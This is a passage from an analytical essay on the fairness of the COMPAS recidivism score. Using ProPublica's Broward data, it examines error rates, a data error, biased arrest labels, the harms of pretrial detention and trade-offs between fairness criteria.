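ProPublica's regression leaves out much of the information COMPAS uses, including questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, which ProPublica did not have. If those answers help to predict rearrest and are correlated with race, a regression that omits them will show their effect as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues raise this objection, and also fault ProPublica for assuming a straight-line relationship between age and the score when they found signs that it is curved. The second criticism doesn't fit the published model, which sorts people into three age bands, although bands that wide are also a crude adjustment.

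Rudin and colleagues then estimated the part of the COMPAS score that comes from age, subtracted it, and tried to predict the rest with and without race. Adding race barely improved the predictions, so they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. This is suggestive, but adding race can leave the overall prediction error almost unchanged even when the two groups' scores differ modestly on average.

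More recently, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalyzed ProPublica's data with methods designed to isolate the effect of race. One weights people so that the Black and non-Black groups are similar in other respects, one matches similar people, and one uses a large collection of decision trees. The estimates of racial bias range from 12 to 19 percent, depending on the method. They consider this stronger evidence than earlier comparisons because the methods are causal. But weighting and matching can balance only the traits in the data, so the missing questionnaire items are a problem here too.

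ProPublica's other reply relied on likelihood ratios. The ratio for a higher-risk label is the share of reoffenders who have it divided by the share of non-reoffenders who have it. In Broward it was 72/45, or 1.61, for Black defendants and 52/23, or 2.23, for white defendants. The label multiplies the estimated odds of reoffending by this ratio, which raises them from 1.06 to 1.70 (a 63 percent chance) for Black defendants and from 0.65 to 1.45 (a 59 percent chance) for white defendants. The label is therefore more informative about white defendants, in the sense that it moves a judge's estimate further.

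We should expect a calibrated score to have unequal likelihood ratios when risk is spread differently in two groups. Groups A and B have ratios of 2.3 and 3.8, even though the score means exactly the same thing in both. ProPublica described likelihood ratios as useful for judging a test independently of the base rate, and took the difference in COMPAS's ratios as a sign that it performs differently across races. But those ratios add little to the unequal error rates from which ProPublica calculated them.

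Another comparison in ProPublica's method paper has a similar weakness. White defendants with high scores were 3.6 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, while for Black defendants the ratio was 3.0. The difference between the ratios fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It also arose partly because Black defendants with low scores reoffended more often than white defendants with low scores, which lowered the ratio for Black defendants.

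### An error in the data, and people in jail

ProPublica meant to study only people it could follow for two years. Its records ended around 1 April 2016, so the sample should have excluded anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the assessment dates and found 998 people assessed after that date, all of whom had reoffended. ProPublica had applied the two-year rule only to people who were not rearrested, and had kept those who were, no matter how recently they had been assessed. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed this when they reused the data.

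Dropping the 998 lowers the two-year rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The effect on the other measures varies:

| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The correction cannot change the false-positive rates, because they involve only people who did not reoffend, and all 998 people wrongly included did reoffend. It barely changes the false-negative rates, because 62 percent of those 998 had the higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction has a larger effect on the figures that a judge would use. After it, about half of the white defendants with the higher-risk label, and 45 percent of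 the Black defendants with it, did not reoffend.

The correction also shows that the identity does not describe a chain of cause and effect. Both base rates fell by about nine points while both false-positive rates stayed the same, because the predictive values fell too. The equation limits which combinations of rates are possible, but it doesn't determine which rate will change when another does.

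Detention can also distort the error rates, because people in jail have little opportunity to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, writing in The Washington Post (2016), note that defendants with scores of 5 to 10 are more likely to be held before trial than those with lower scores. If a high-scoring person were counted as not reoffending while detained, the detention itself would produce a false positive. ProPublica reduced this risk by using jail and prison records and counting people as not reoffending only if they had spent two years at liberty. But that rule excludes people who spent long periods in custody, and nobody knows whether they would have reoffended if free.

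Leaving detained people out of the statistics can distort the error rates considerably. Suppose judges in the invented example detain 20 of the 50 people in group A who have the higher-risk label, and the county then drops those 20 from its statistics. If they are typical of the 50, the 30 who remain include 21 who reoffend and 9 who do not. The measured false-positive rate falls from 30 to 20 percent (9 of 44), and the false-negative rate rises from 30 to 42 percent (15 of 36), although neither the score nor anyone's risk has changed. The effect on the gap between two groups depends on how many people judges detain in each, and on whether they pick out those who really are more dangerous. ProPublica's error tables for Broward contain neither piece of information.

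### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

The base rates in all these calculations are rates of arrest. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people whom ProPublica counted as not reoffending had probably committed offences that nobody traced to them. Any of them labelled higher risk were wrongly counted as false positives, and any labelled low risk were false negatives that the analysis missed.

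Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this point against the base-rate objection. They know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and point out that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, found that if the true base rates were equal, the gap in error rates would in most cases grow rather than disappear.

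For simplicity, they assumed that police catch every Black defendant who reoffends but miss some white defendants who do, and that nobody is arrested for something they did not do. To bring the white base rate up to the Black one, about 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest must in fact have reoffended. The effect then depends on which labels those 296 people had. The following figures apply their method to ProPublica's counts:

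| Labels of the 296 unseen white reoffenders | White false-positive rate | White false-negative rate | White positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| Same mix as white defendants with no new arrest | 23% | 55% | 67% |
| Same mix as white defendants who were rearrested | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All higher risk | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| *White defendants as ProPublica counted them* | *23%* | *48%* | *59%* |
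| *Black defendants as ProPublica counted them* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

If the unseen reoffenders mostly had low scores, the gap in false-positive rates would narrow, but the gap in false-negative rates would widen. If they mostly had high scores, the reverse would happen. Fogliato and colleagues proved that the true rates for white defendants cannot move towards those of Black defendants on both measures at once. If the mix were intermediate, which seems the most plausible case, both gaps would be at least as large as ProPublica reported.

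Reversing the gap in false-positive rates would take more extreme assumptions. More than 710 white defendants, nearly half of those with no new arrest, would have to have reoffended without being arrested, all of them with low-risk labels, while every Black defendant who reoffended was arrested. The gap could also close if police missed more offences by Black defendants. The false-positive rates would be equal if 502 of the 805 Black false positives had in fact reoffended and every white defendant who reoffended had been arrested, but the gap in false-negative rates would then be wider. Any Black defendants whom police arrested for offences they had not committed belong among the non-reoffenders, and counting them there would raise the Black false-positive rate if more than 45 percent of them had the higher-risk label.

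Unequal policing threatens Northpointe's defence more than it threatens ProPublica's finding. If the unseen white reoffenders had the same mix of labels as the ones police caught, the higher-risk label would be right for 77 percent of the white defendants who received it and 63 percent of the Black defendants who did, so predictive parity would no longer hold. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that COMPAS could also fail a standard statistical test of calibration with as few as 20 unseen white reoffenders, in the worst case where all 20 had a score of 8. When they limited the share of reoffenders who could be unseen at any one score, 30 were enough.

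Offences that don't lead to arrest can also make a calibrated tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues used sentencing data from Pennsylvania to build a score that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The score could still have been calibrated if about 7 percent of the white people who reoffended had escaped arrest.

Policing is more unequal for some offences than for others. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence they found suggests that unequal enforcement plays no major part. A later paper, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), found that arrest rates for assault and robbery are generally higher for white offenders. One explanation it considers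 is that police devote fewer resources to the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. The arrest rates also varied widely by place. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes the bias from unequal policing as very difficult to measure and highly dependent on the type of crime and the location. A correction estimated for drug arrests in one city could therefore be the wrong size, or even go in the wrong direction, for robberies in another.

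Arrests affect the scores as well as the outcomes, because most tools count earlier arrests or convictions. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure this effect in four other risk tools, using records from Harris County, Texas. They first matched Black and white people of the same sex and similar age and arrest record, and found that Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offences of each type lead to no arrest in each group, added simulated offences to people's records and matched them again. Among people with similar estimated offending, Black people scored 4.5 to 11.0 points higher. This estimate depends on applying national arrest rates to a single county, and the study did not test COMPAS. But the mechanism would apply to any score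 that uses arrest records. If two people commit the same offences and police arrest one of them more often, that person will look riskier at the next assessment.

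## When does a wrong label hurt the person who gets it?

A false positive does very little harm to a defendant until somebody acts on the label. A judge in Broward might set a higher bond for a man with a score of 7, while a probation officer elsewhere might use the same score to find him a place in a drug treatment programme. The table shows how each error affects the person in three common uses of the score.

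| What the higher-risk label triggers | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Detention or a longer sentence | He loses his liberty, and perhaps a job or a home, although he would have stayed out of trouble | He keeps his liberty, and later faces a new charge |
| Closer supervision | He must report to an officer, take drug tests or wear a monitor, and has more rules to break | He is free of these conditions, but also of any useful contact that came with them |
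| Treatment or housing support | He gets help that he did not need to avoid arrest, which is a gain if he wants it and a burden if he does not | He misses help that might have prevented the new offence |

ProPublica was concerned with the first row, which is also where economists have the best estimates of the harm.

### What detention costs the person detained

Judges tend to detain people with longer records and worse prospects, so a simple comparison of detained and released defendants would exaggerate the harm of detention. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing defendants assigned to strict and lenient bail judges. Courts in Philadelphia and Miami assign cases to bail judges more or less at random, so one defendant can be detained and a similar one released because they had different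 judges. If people assigned to strict judges do worse later than people assigned to lenient ones, detention is the likely cause.

The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) describes a study of more than 420,000 defendants. Pretrial detention had no net effect on future crime, but it made conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. The economists think detention weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations, since a guilty plea can be the quickest way out of jail.

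*Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) used a similar method but allowed for the possibility that a magistrate who is strict about shoplifting is lenient about robbery. Detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, against an average of 50 percent, and guilty pleas accounted for 5.3 of those points. *Bail Reform and Pretrial Release* (Lacoe, Skog and Bird, 2024) found similar evidence after a ruling made San Francisco's criminal court set bail according to what defendants could pay. Detention before trial fell by 11 percent, and conviction rates among released defendants fell by 3 percentage points, mostly because fewer of them took plea bargains. This evidence is weaker because the study compares periods before and after the ruling, and the mix of people released may have changed, although the result held when the researchers matched similar defendants.

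A mistaken prediction about a defendant's future behavior can make him more likely to be convicted of the offense he is already charged with. That conviction then goes on his record and may raise his score in the next risk assessment.

The effects on work are less certain. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) reports estimates from the 2018 study, which linked court records to tax records. Three to four years after the bail hearing, detention lowered the chance of having a formal job by an estimated 9.4 percentage points, from a base of about 38 percent. The standard error is 5.7 points, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 2. The evidence is firmer that detention reduced the share of people who received the earned income tax credit, a payment to low earners that depends on having work. The estimated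 fall is 10.5 points, with a standard error of 4.9.

Dobbie and Yang put the combined loss of wages, unemployment insurance and tax credits at $1,450 a year, or about $29,000 over a working life. They apply the figure to people detained for as little as three days. They assume that the loss continues until retirement, and the largest part, $948 a year in wages, has a standard error of $1,128. The estimate is much better read as a sign that brief detention can do lasting damage than as the dollar cost of each false positive.

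The estimates also cover only the defendants about whom judges disagree, roughly 13 percent of the total, and do not separate those who would have stayed out of trouble from those who would not. The effects were larger for defendants with no offence in the previous year, which suggests that some false positives lose more than average.

Detention before trial is the only imprisonment many people serve. Over 40 percent of those detained in Philadelphia and Miami were never convicted, and nearly 70 percent spent no further time in jail or prison. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) quotes a public defender describing clients in service jobs "where if you're gone for a day, you lose your job".

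### From unequal error rates to unequal penalties

Chouldechova worked out what unequal error rates would do to the average penalty in each group under a very simple policy. Everyone with the low-risk label gets a lighter penalty, tL, and everyone with the higher-risk label gets a heavier one, tH. She uses "penalty" loosely, so that it can mean a bail amount as well as a sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the share who get the heavier penalty is the false-positive rate. The gap between the average penalties of Black and white defendants in this group is therefore:

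(tH − tL) × (Black false-positive rate − white false-positive rate)

Among people who do reoffend, the false-negative rate is the share who get the lighter penalty, so the gap is:

(tH − tL) × (white false-negative rate − Black false-negative rate)

Suppose that Broward held people with the low-risk label for 10 days before trial and people with the higher-risk label for 30. These penalties are invented, but with ProPublica's counts they give the following averages:

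| Average days in jail | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 19.0 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Reoffended | 24.4 | 20.5 | 3.9 |
| Everyone | 21.8 | 17.0 | 4.8 |

Black defendants spend longer in jail in both rows, whether or not they reoffend. When the label brings a penalty, their higher false-positive rate and lower false-negative rate both add to the time they serve, rather than cancelling out. If the lighter penalty were no jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would be 1.9 times as likely to be jailed as white defendants who did not reoffend.

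Chouldechova also proved an upper limit on such gaps, which depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. She found that, for Black and white defendants, 24.5 percent of each group's COMPAS score distribution lies outside the other's. So in the invented example, no single cut-off could make the overall difference larger than 4.9 days. ProPublica's cut-off score of 5 produces a difference very close to that maximum.

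Chouldechova found that among people charged only with misdemeanours, the least serious crimes, Black defendants had higher false-positive rates than white defendants with a similar number of earlier offences. The gap is therefore not confined to defendants with serious charges and long records.

In the model, judges follow the label and treat it the same way for everyone, but real judges have discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Albright of bail recommendations based on risk scores. Judges in the study departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants, demanding cash bail when the tool had not recommended it. When this happens, the low-risk label protects Black defendants less. If judges in the example held Black defendants with that label for 12 days instead of 10, the gap among people who did not reoffend would grow from 4.3 days to 5.4, even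 though the error rates had not changed.

### When the label brings help

Chouldechova analyzed only penalties, but noted that some agencies use risk scores to decide how to reduce people's risk, in which case the high-risk label may be a benefit. Her formula also works for benefits. If the higher-risk label brought a $200 grant instead of 20 more days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would get $43 more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

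Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (Yale Law Journal, 2019) bases a proposal for reform on this reversal. Mayson argues that blame for a past act can justify punishment, but risk is only an estimate of what may happen if nothing changes. The right response to risk is therefore whatever does most to prevent harm, including harm from the response itself. She finds little evidence that restraint meets this test. Detention prevents crimes outside the jail while it lasts but may lead to more of them later, and GPS monitoring imposes heavy burdens with only weak evidence that it deters crime. She concludes that courts should respond to high risk with support by default, such as help with housing, work or treatment, and reserve restraint for people who pose an acute threat. Under that policy, she writes, a higher false-positive rate among Black defendants would be "an asset".

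The philosopher David Gray Grant defends equalized odds as a requirement of fairness. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has also argued that an excess of false positives among Black inmates seems unfair to them if it leads to incarceration, but not if it leads to a useful service.

Long uses a similar case to argue against the view that false-positive rates should always be equal. Suppose a county gives cash to people likely to be rearrested, defined as those who score 5 or higher. Among defendants who did not reoffend, a larger share of Black than of white defendants would get the money. To make these shares equal without changing the rule for white defendants, the county would have to require a higher score from Black defendants. A Black defendant with a score of 5 would then get nothing, while a white defendant with the same score and about the same chance of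 rearrest would be paid.

These cases show that a false-positive rate can't be judged morally until one knows what follows from the label, but they don't show that actual programmes are purely beneficial. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, expects a false positive that leads to support to do less harm than one that leads to control, but adds that this depends on how welcome and how restrictive the support is. In Mayson's main example, a Philadelphia court that helps people after prison, judges and volunteers find participants homes, jobs and counselling, and help them recover suspended driving licences. But the court also sanctions people who break its conditions, though sparingly. A person who would have stayed out of trouble on his own could be penalised for missing an appointment that he never needed.

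People may also not receive the promised help. Mayson describes a policing strategy called focused deterrence, in which officers identify the people most likely to be involved in violence, offer them social support, and threaten harsher punishment for even small offences. In practice, she reports, the support tends to be left out. Early evidence from Chicago suggested that the people identified there did not get it and faced only the threat of harsher punishment.

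A shortage of places can produce a similar result without any bad faith. In Broward, 3,028 Black and white defendants were labelled higher-risk. If a programme had 1,000 places and filled them by lottery from this group, about 539 of the 805 Black false positives would not get a place. The label would be useless to them at best, and harmful if a judge or probation officer also saw it.

Several officials can easily end up using the same score. In Wisconsin, where COMPAS affects both programmes and supervision, a man wrongly given a high score might receive a place in a job scheme and an extra year of strict supervision. Whether the error hurt him depends on the combined effect of all its consequences. Some developers try to limit those consequences. Mayson notes that the designers of a proposed sentencing tool in Pennsylvania meant it only to identify people on whom a court should order a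 fuller report. Even then, the report might reveal a need for treatment or give the judge a reason to be stricter.

Stigma is harder to measure. Employers and neighbours may think less of someone if they find out that the person is in a programme for people at high risk of violence. Russell cites a study as showing that contact with the juvenile justice system can double a young person's chance of arrest as an adult, but that study was about incarceration, so it is poor evidence that mentoring or job training would do similar damage.

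Effective support also makes false positives hard to count, because it turns some correct forecasts into apparent errors. Over 11 years, 15 percent of participants in the Philadelphia court were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 36 percent of similar people outside the programme. By the definition used for Broward, about 85 of every 100 participants would be false positives. But if the comparison is sound, about 21 of those 85 would have been rearrested or had their parole revoked without the programme, so the label was right for them and the help worked. The comparison may overstate the court's effect, because people who enrolled could have been more motivated than those who did not. Mayson, who discloses that she once volunteered there, is also sympathetic to the court.

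### Does a false negative benefit the person?

Vernon Prater got a low score and went on to burgle a warehouse. Whether a mistake like this benefits the person scored, as it appears to, depends on what treatment he was entitled to.

Before trial, the law presumes a defendant innocent. Long grants for the sake of argument that pretrial detention is sometimes justified, but thinks it plausible that detention violates the rights even of people who would have been rearrested. If that is right, a person wrongly labeled low-risk who stays free gets only what every defendant is owed, and the people with a complaint are those the court detained, including those correctly labeled high-risk.

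Someone who accepts that courts may detain dangerous people will think a defendant who is labeled low risk but reoffends, a false negative, was lucky. He benefits from the court's ignorance but has no claim to it, and he could not object if better information had led the judge to detain him. In Broward, white defendants who reoffended had this luck far more often than Black defendants who reoffended. It is awkward for a Black defendant to complain that he was denied an undeserved advantage, but he can more easily complain that he spent weeks in jail while others who went on to do the same thing did not.

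Detention would have kept the false negative from offending for a few weeks, but on average it has been found to have no net effect on future crime. This counts against the general claim that release is no advantage to false negatives because it leaves them free to commit crimes that will send them to prison.

A false negative is more clearly a loss when the label brings help. The Philadelphia court admits only people whom a federal risk tool rates as medium to high risk of violent reoffending. A man wrongly rated as low risk cannot enter, so he gets no help finding a home or a job before he reoffends. If Broward had used COMPAS to allocate this kind of support, nearly half of the white defendants who went on to reoffend would have missed it. Mayson's reversal would apply to them as well, because the error that spares them a penalty would deprive them of help. Missing the support would be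 a real loss only for those it would have kept out of trouble, and Mayson finds very little evidence about which measures work for individuals.

In lending, by contrast, a favourable mistake can itself do harm. A lender's algorithm predicts repayment, so a positive result gets the applicant a loan. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) explains that when such predictions are uncertain, applicants from groups with lower average outcomes tend to have higher false-negative rates, so a larger share of those who would have repaid are refused. Black defendants in Broward who did not reoffend were in a similar position, but the error that hurt them is called a false positive because "positive" there means a prediction of reoffending.

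A mistaken release and a mistaken loan are less alike. A defendant whom a judge releases by mistake has his liberty, while a borrower who gets a loan he cannot repay still has the debt. He may lose the house or car that secured it, and the default can make it harder to borrow again. But he applied for the loan and probably knew something about his own finances that the lender did not. A lender that approved more applicants from a disadvantaged group to reduce wrongful refusals would probably also give more of them loans they could not afford. Whether the group gained would depend on how many repaid and how badly default hurt the others. Releasing more defendants has no equivalent drawback for the defendants themselves, apart from the risk of a new charge.

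### Does the same error cost some people more?

All the comparisons so far treat a needless month in jail as equally bad for everyone. Russell asks whether the same error means something different for Black people, given their long history of over-involvement with criminal justice. Long says there are many reasons to believe detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities, but gives no figures.

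Money bail is the simplest reason to think that a wrong label hurts some defendants more than others. Bail bond companies commonly charge a nonrefundable fee of 10 percent of the bail amount, or $500 for a bail of $5,000. People detained in Philadelphia and Miami had an average income of $4,524 in the year before arrest, so the fee would take 11 percent of a year's income from a typical defendant there and a trivial share from a well-paid one. A score that leads a judge to set bail too high therefore hurts a poor defendant more, and may keep him in jail when a richer one would go home.

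The evidence on whether being detained does more harm to Black defendants than to white ones is indirect. In *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, Dobbie and Yang cite research finding that a criminal record is a greater obstacle to work for minority job-seekers. Since detention makes conviction more likely, it could well do more damage to their prospects. Dobbie and Yang also found that the link between a county's detention rate and its employment rate is typically stronger for groups such as working-age Black people. But this would happen even if each detention did everyone the same harm, because courts detain a larger share of Black defendants. In the 75 largest US counties in 2009, 40 percent of Black felony defendants stayed in jail because they had not paid bail, compared with 28 percent of white ones.

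Some findings could suggest the opposite. The harm was greater for people with no offence in the previous year. A person without a job also has no wages to lose, although he may have less to fall back on. Needless detention could cost a better-off defendant more money but a smaller share of what he has.

If a wrong label affects the groups differently, Long argues, the cut-offs should differ too. When needless detention does more harm to one group, a judge should require a higher risk before detaining its members. If that group is Black defendants, this would lower their false-positive rate, as supporters of equal error rates also want, but Long's reason is the greater harm, not base rates or equal percentages. His principle would conflict with equal error rates in his cash-transfer case. If the money did more good for Black defendants, the principle would favour giving it to them at a lower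 score, which would widen the gap in false-positive rates.

Long leaves open whose interests should count. If a judge may consider the harm to a defendant's family and friends, it seems to follow that the judge could be quicker to detain irritating people, because fewer people would miss them. Counting only the harm to the defendant would avoid this, but more than half of the people in jail awaiting trial have children under 18, and it would be strange to ignore what detention does to those children.

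These further harms may be only part of what makes needless detention wrong. It arguably also violates a right, which is just as strong when the defendant has no job to lose. If the loss of liberty is the main wrong, the case for separate cut-offs is weaker, though large differences in the other harms could still matter. Long does not settle how to weigh rights against welfare.

A judge could also ask about each defendant's work, housing and children instead of using race as a guide to their circumstances. A cut-off based on race would give a prosperous Black defendant more leeway than a destitute white one. But if judges were slower to detain people with jobs to lose, they would favour defendants who were already better off, since only 32 percent of those detained in Philadelphia and Miami had been employed in the year before their arrest.

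## Do a group's error rates show how the group fares?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a group's false-positive rate depends heavily on who enters the courts, and that it can fall while life for the group gets worse. They call it a misconception to treat the rate as a measure of how well the whole group is doing, so a group at 45 percent is not necessarily faring worse than one at 23 percent.

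### More arrests, lower rate

Suppose prosecutors start to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against Black people. The people newly arrested pose little risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The policy arguably hurts Black communities, yet it lowers the false-positive rate for Black defendants.

For example, group A has 50 people at 70 percent risk and 50 at 30 percent. Judges detain everyone above 50 percent, and police then arrest another 50 members of the group, all at 30 percent risk.

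| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested | 100 | 150 |
| People detained | 50 | 50 |
| False positives | 15 | 15 |
| Everyone who would not reoffend | 50 | 85 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 17.6% |
| False negatives | 15 | 30 |
| Everyone who would reoffend | 50 | 65 |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 46% |

Judges treat nobody better than before, and 50 more people have an arrest on their record. Yet the false-positive rate has fallen and the false-negative rate has risen, as they would if the court had become more lenient. The 15 additional people who reoffend would have been free without the arrests too, so the higher false-negative rate does not mean that the public is less safe. If police later dropped the policy, the false-positive rate would return to 30 percent even though the group's situation had improved.

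The false-positive rate falls in the example because the pool of defendants changes. If the same 150 people came before the court in both years, a lower rate would mean that fewer of them needlessly lost their liberty. A county could instead divide the false positives by the number of residents in the group. With 1,000 residents, that gives 15 per 1,000 both before and after the arrests, so the apparent improvement disappears. But this figure would still leave out the harm of the new policy, because being arrested and then correctly released does not count as an error.

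### Worse predictions, lower rate

A false-positive rate can also fall because a score has become less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this with the Broward data. They estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a new violent offence and used a cut-off of 25 percent. Initially, the estimates ranked people about equally well in both groups. A person who reoffended had a higher estimate than one who did not 76 percent of the time among Black defendants and 75 percent among white defendants. Yet Black defendants had a much higher false-positive rate.

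The researchers then made the risk estimates for Black defendants less precise by pooling some high-risk people with some low-risk people and giving everyone in the pool its average risk. They enlarged the pool step by step. The two groups' false-positive rates became equal only when the ranking figure for Black defendants had dropped to 57 percent (50 percent is pure chance). The Black defendants detained at that point were, in the researchers' words, "simply unlucky" rather than the most dangerous.

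Group B has 20 people at 70 percent risk and 80 at 30 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, judges detain the 20 high-risk people, and the false-positive rate is 9.7 percent. If the county loses the files of half the people at each risk level and gives them all the group's average score of 38 percent, judges detain only the 10 high-risk people whose files remain. The false-positive rate halves to 4.8 percent, and 7 people who will reoffend go free because their files were lost.

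Three people in group B who would have been detained needlessly also keep their liberty, so the lower rate does reflect a gain for some defendants. But it does not count the loss to the victims of the other seven. The effect also depends on the cut-off. If it were 35 percent, judges would detain everyone whose file was missing, and the false-positive rate would rise from 10 to 55 percent. In Broward, 21 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest for violence, which is below the 25 percent cut-off, so blurring their scores moved people into the group that judges would release.

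This result weakens one practical argument for equal false-positive rates. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues had suggested that requiring equal rates would push developers to gather better information about the group with more errors. In Broward, the information about Black defendants was no worse, and a developer could have met the requirement by discarding some of it.

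A false-positive rate averages over everyone above the cut-off, including people far above it, but moving the cut-off from 50 to 55 percent affects only the people between those two points. Whether the move is good for a group depends on whether detaining those people prevents enough crime to justify the harm. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the cut-off is in the right place, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality.

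### Who are the victims of a lenient error?

Many white defendants in Broward who went on to reoffend had been labelled low-risk. The label helped many of them, but other people suffered the new offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that victims of violence usually know the offender, and infer that detaining a dangerous person mostly benefits that person's own community. If so, a court that is too lenient towards one group's defendants leaves potential victims in the same group less protected.

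The US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a large sample of people each year about crimes against them. In *BJS Releases Violent Victimization by Race or Hispanic Origin, 2008–2021*, its director, Alexis Piquero, said that white, Black and Hispanic victims were each most likely to face an offender from their own group in 2017 to 2021. *Violent Victimization by Race or Hispanic Origin, 2008–2021* (Thompson and Tapp, 2024) reports about 3.1 million violent incidents with Black victims for the same years. The victims described the offender as Black in 1.9 million of these.

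That is 61 percent, but it answers a question about victims. A judge deciding whether to release a Black defendant would need to know how often the victims of Black offenders are Black, and this requires a different denominator. Both shares can be calculated from the bureau's counts:

| Violent incidents, 2017–21 | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender from the same group, as a share of incidents with victims from this group | 61% | 55% | 35% |
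| Victim from the same group, as a share of incidents with offenders from this group | 35% | 79% | 42% |

Black people were the victims in only about a third of the incidents with Black offenders, largely because the white population is so much bigger. That is still far higher than the 12 percent of all incidents in which they were the victims. The argument that leniency harms the defendant's own group is therefore strong for white defendants but weaker for Black defendants, at least when "community" means everyone of the same race in the country. In a mostly Black neighbourhood, the share of Black victims would presumably be much higher.

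The survey is limited as evidence about the crimes that judges fear most. It relies on victims' perceptions of the offender's race, and victims did not know the race in about one in nine incidents with Black or white victims. It leaves out homicide because the bureau interviews victims. Nearly two-thirds of the violence it records is simple assault.

### An account for the whole community

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has proposed judging a risk tool by all of its benefits and harms to the minority community. He would count the crimes prevented as well as the harm that detention does to families. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Huq for the possibility that detaining a Black defendant does more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different cut-offs for the two groups.

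To illustrate such an account with invented values, suppose that detaining one person does his community 1 unit of harm, and that preventing a violent offence brings 4 units of benefit. Detention is then worthwhile when the risk is above 1/4, or 25 percent. If the effects on children and partners raise the harm to 1.5 units, the cut-off rises to 37.5 percent.

The risk above which detention benefits the group rises further if some of the benefit goes to people outside it. Suppose the harm from detention is still 1 unit, and 79 percent of victims belong to the defendant's own group, as in the survey's figures for white offenders. The group then gains 0.79 × 4 units from each prevented offence, so detention benefits it only above a risk of about 32 percent. The survey's figure for Black offenders is 35 percent, which puts the threshold at about 71 percent. These thresholds are what would be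 best for each group taken alone, and a court could not simply adopt them, because victims outside the group matter too. But on a community account, much less detention of Black defendants can be justified even if Black victims are given full weight.

The benefit from prevented crime is also uncertain. The study of bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami found that pretrial detention had no net effect on future crime. If that is generally true, detention mostly postpones offences, and this benefit, the main one in the account, shrinks towards zero.

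Judging how a group fares also requires weighing harms against benefits. For Black residents of Broward, that means deciding how many weeks of one person's liberty to give up to prevent one assault. A woman whose son is in jail may give a different answer from a woman whose son is in hospital after a robbery, though both belong to the group, and some people have been in both positions. Corbett-Davies and Goel avoid this problem by assuming that harms and benefits are about the same for everyone, in which case a single cut-off can be best for each community as well as for society as a whole.

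It is hard to say who could speak for such a group, because a public defender represents defendants and a victims' organisation represents victims. An elected official or a survey would represent more people, but a large majority who each gain a little safety could outvote the few who lose their liberty. One could ask what residents would choose if they did not know whether they would become defendants or victims. But real residents know a good deal about their chances, and a pensioner has much less reason than a teenager to worry about being detained by mistake. Even if the community benefits overall, a detained person might reasonably deny that his neighbours' safety determines what the court owes him.

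### What equal false-positive rates might cost

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, including Huq, estimated how much public safety Broward would lose if it equalised false-positive rates. They used ProPublica's records for 3,377 Black and white defendants who either were arrested for a new violent offence within two years or spent two years at liberty without such an arrest. They estimated each person's risk with their own model, which used everything in the data except race and ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did.

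They then compared rules for choosing whom to detain. Every rule had to detain 30 percent of defendants, the share with a COMPAS score of 5 or more. The safest rule uses one cut-off for everybody. It would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants, with false-positive rates of 32 and 14 percent.

The researchers proved that, if false-positive rates must be equal, the safest rule has a separate cut-off for each group. Within a group, the rule should never detain a low-risk person while releasing a high-risk one. Suppose a court has detained three people at 30 percent risk and released seven at 70 percent. Releasing the three removes 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 expected false positives, and detaining the seven adds 7 × 0.3 = 2.1. The false-positive rate stays the same, but the court now prevents 4.9 expected offences instead of 0.9. Swaps like this remain possible until everyone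 in the group above some cut-off is detained and everyone below it is free.

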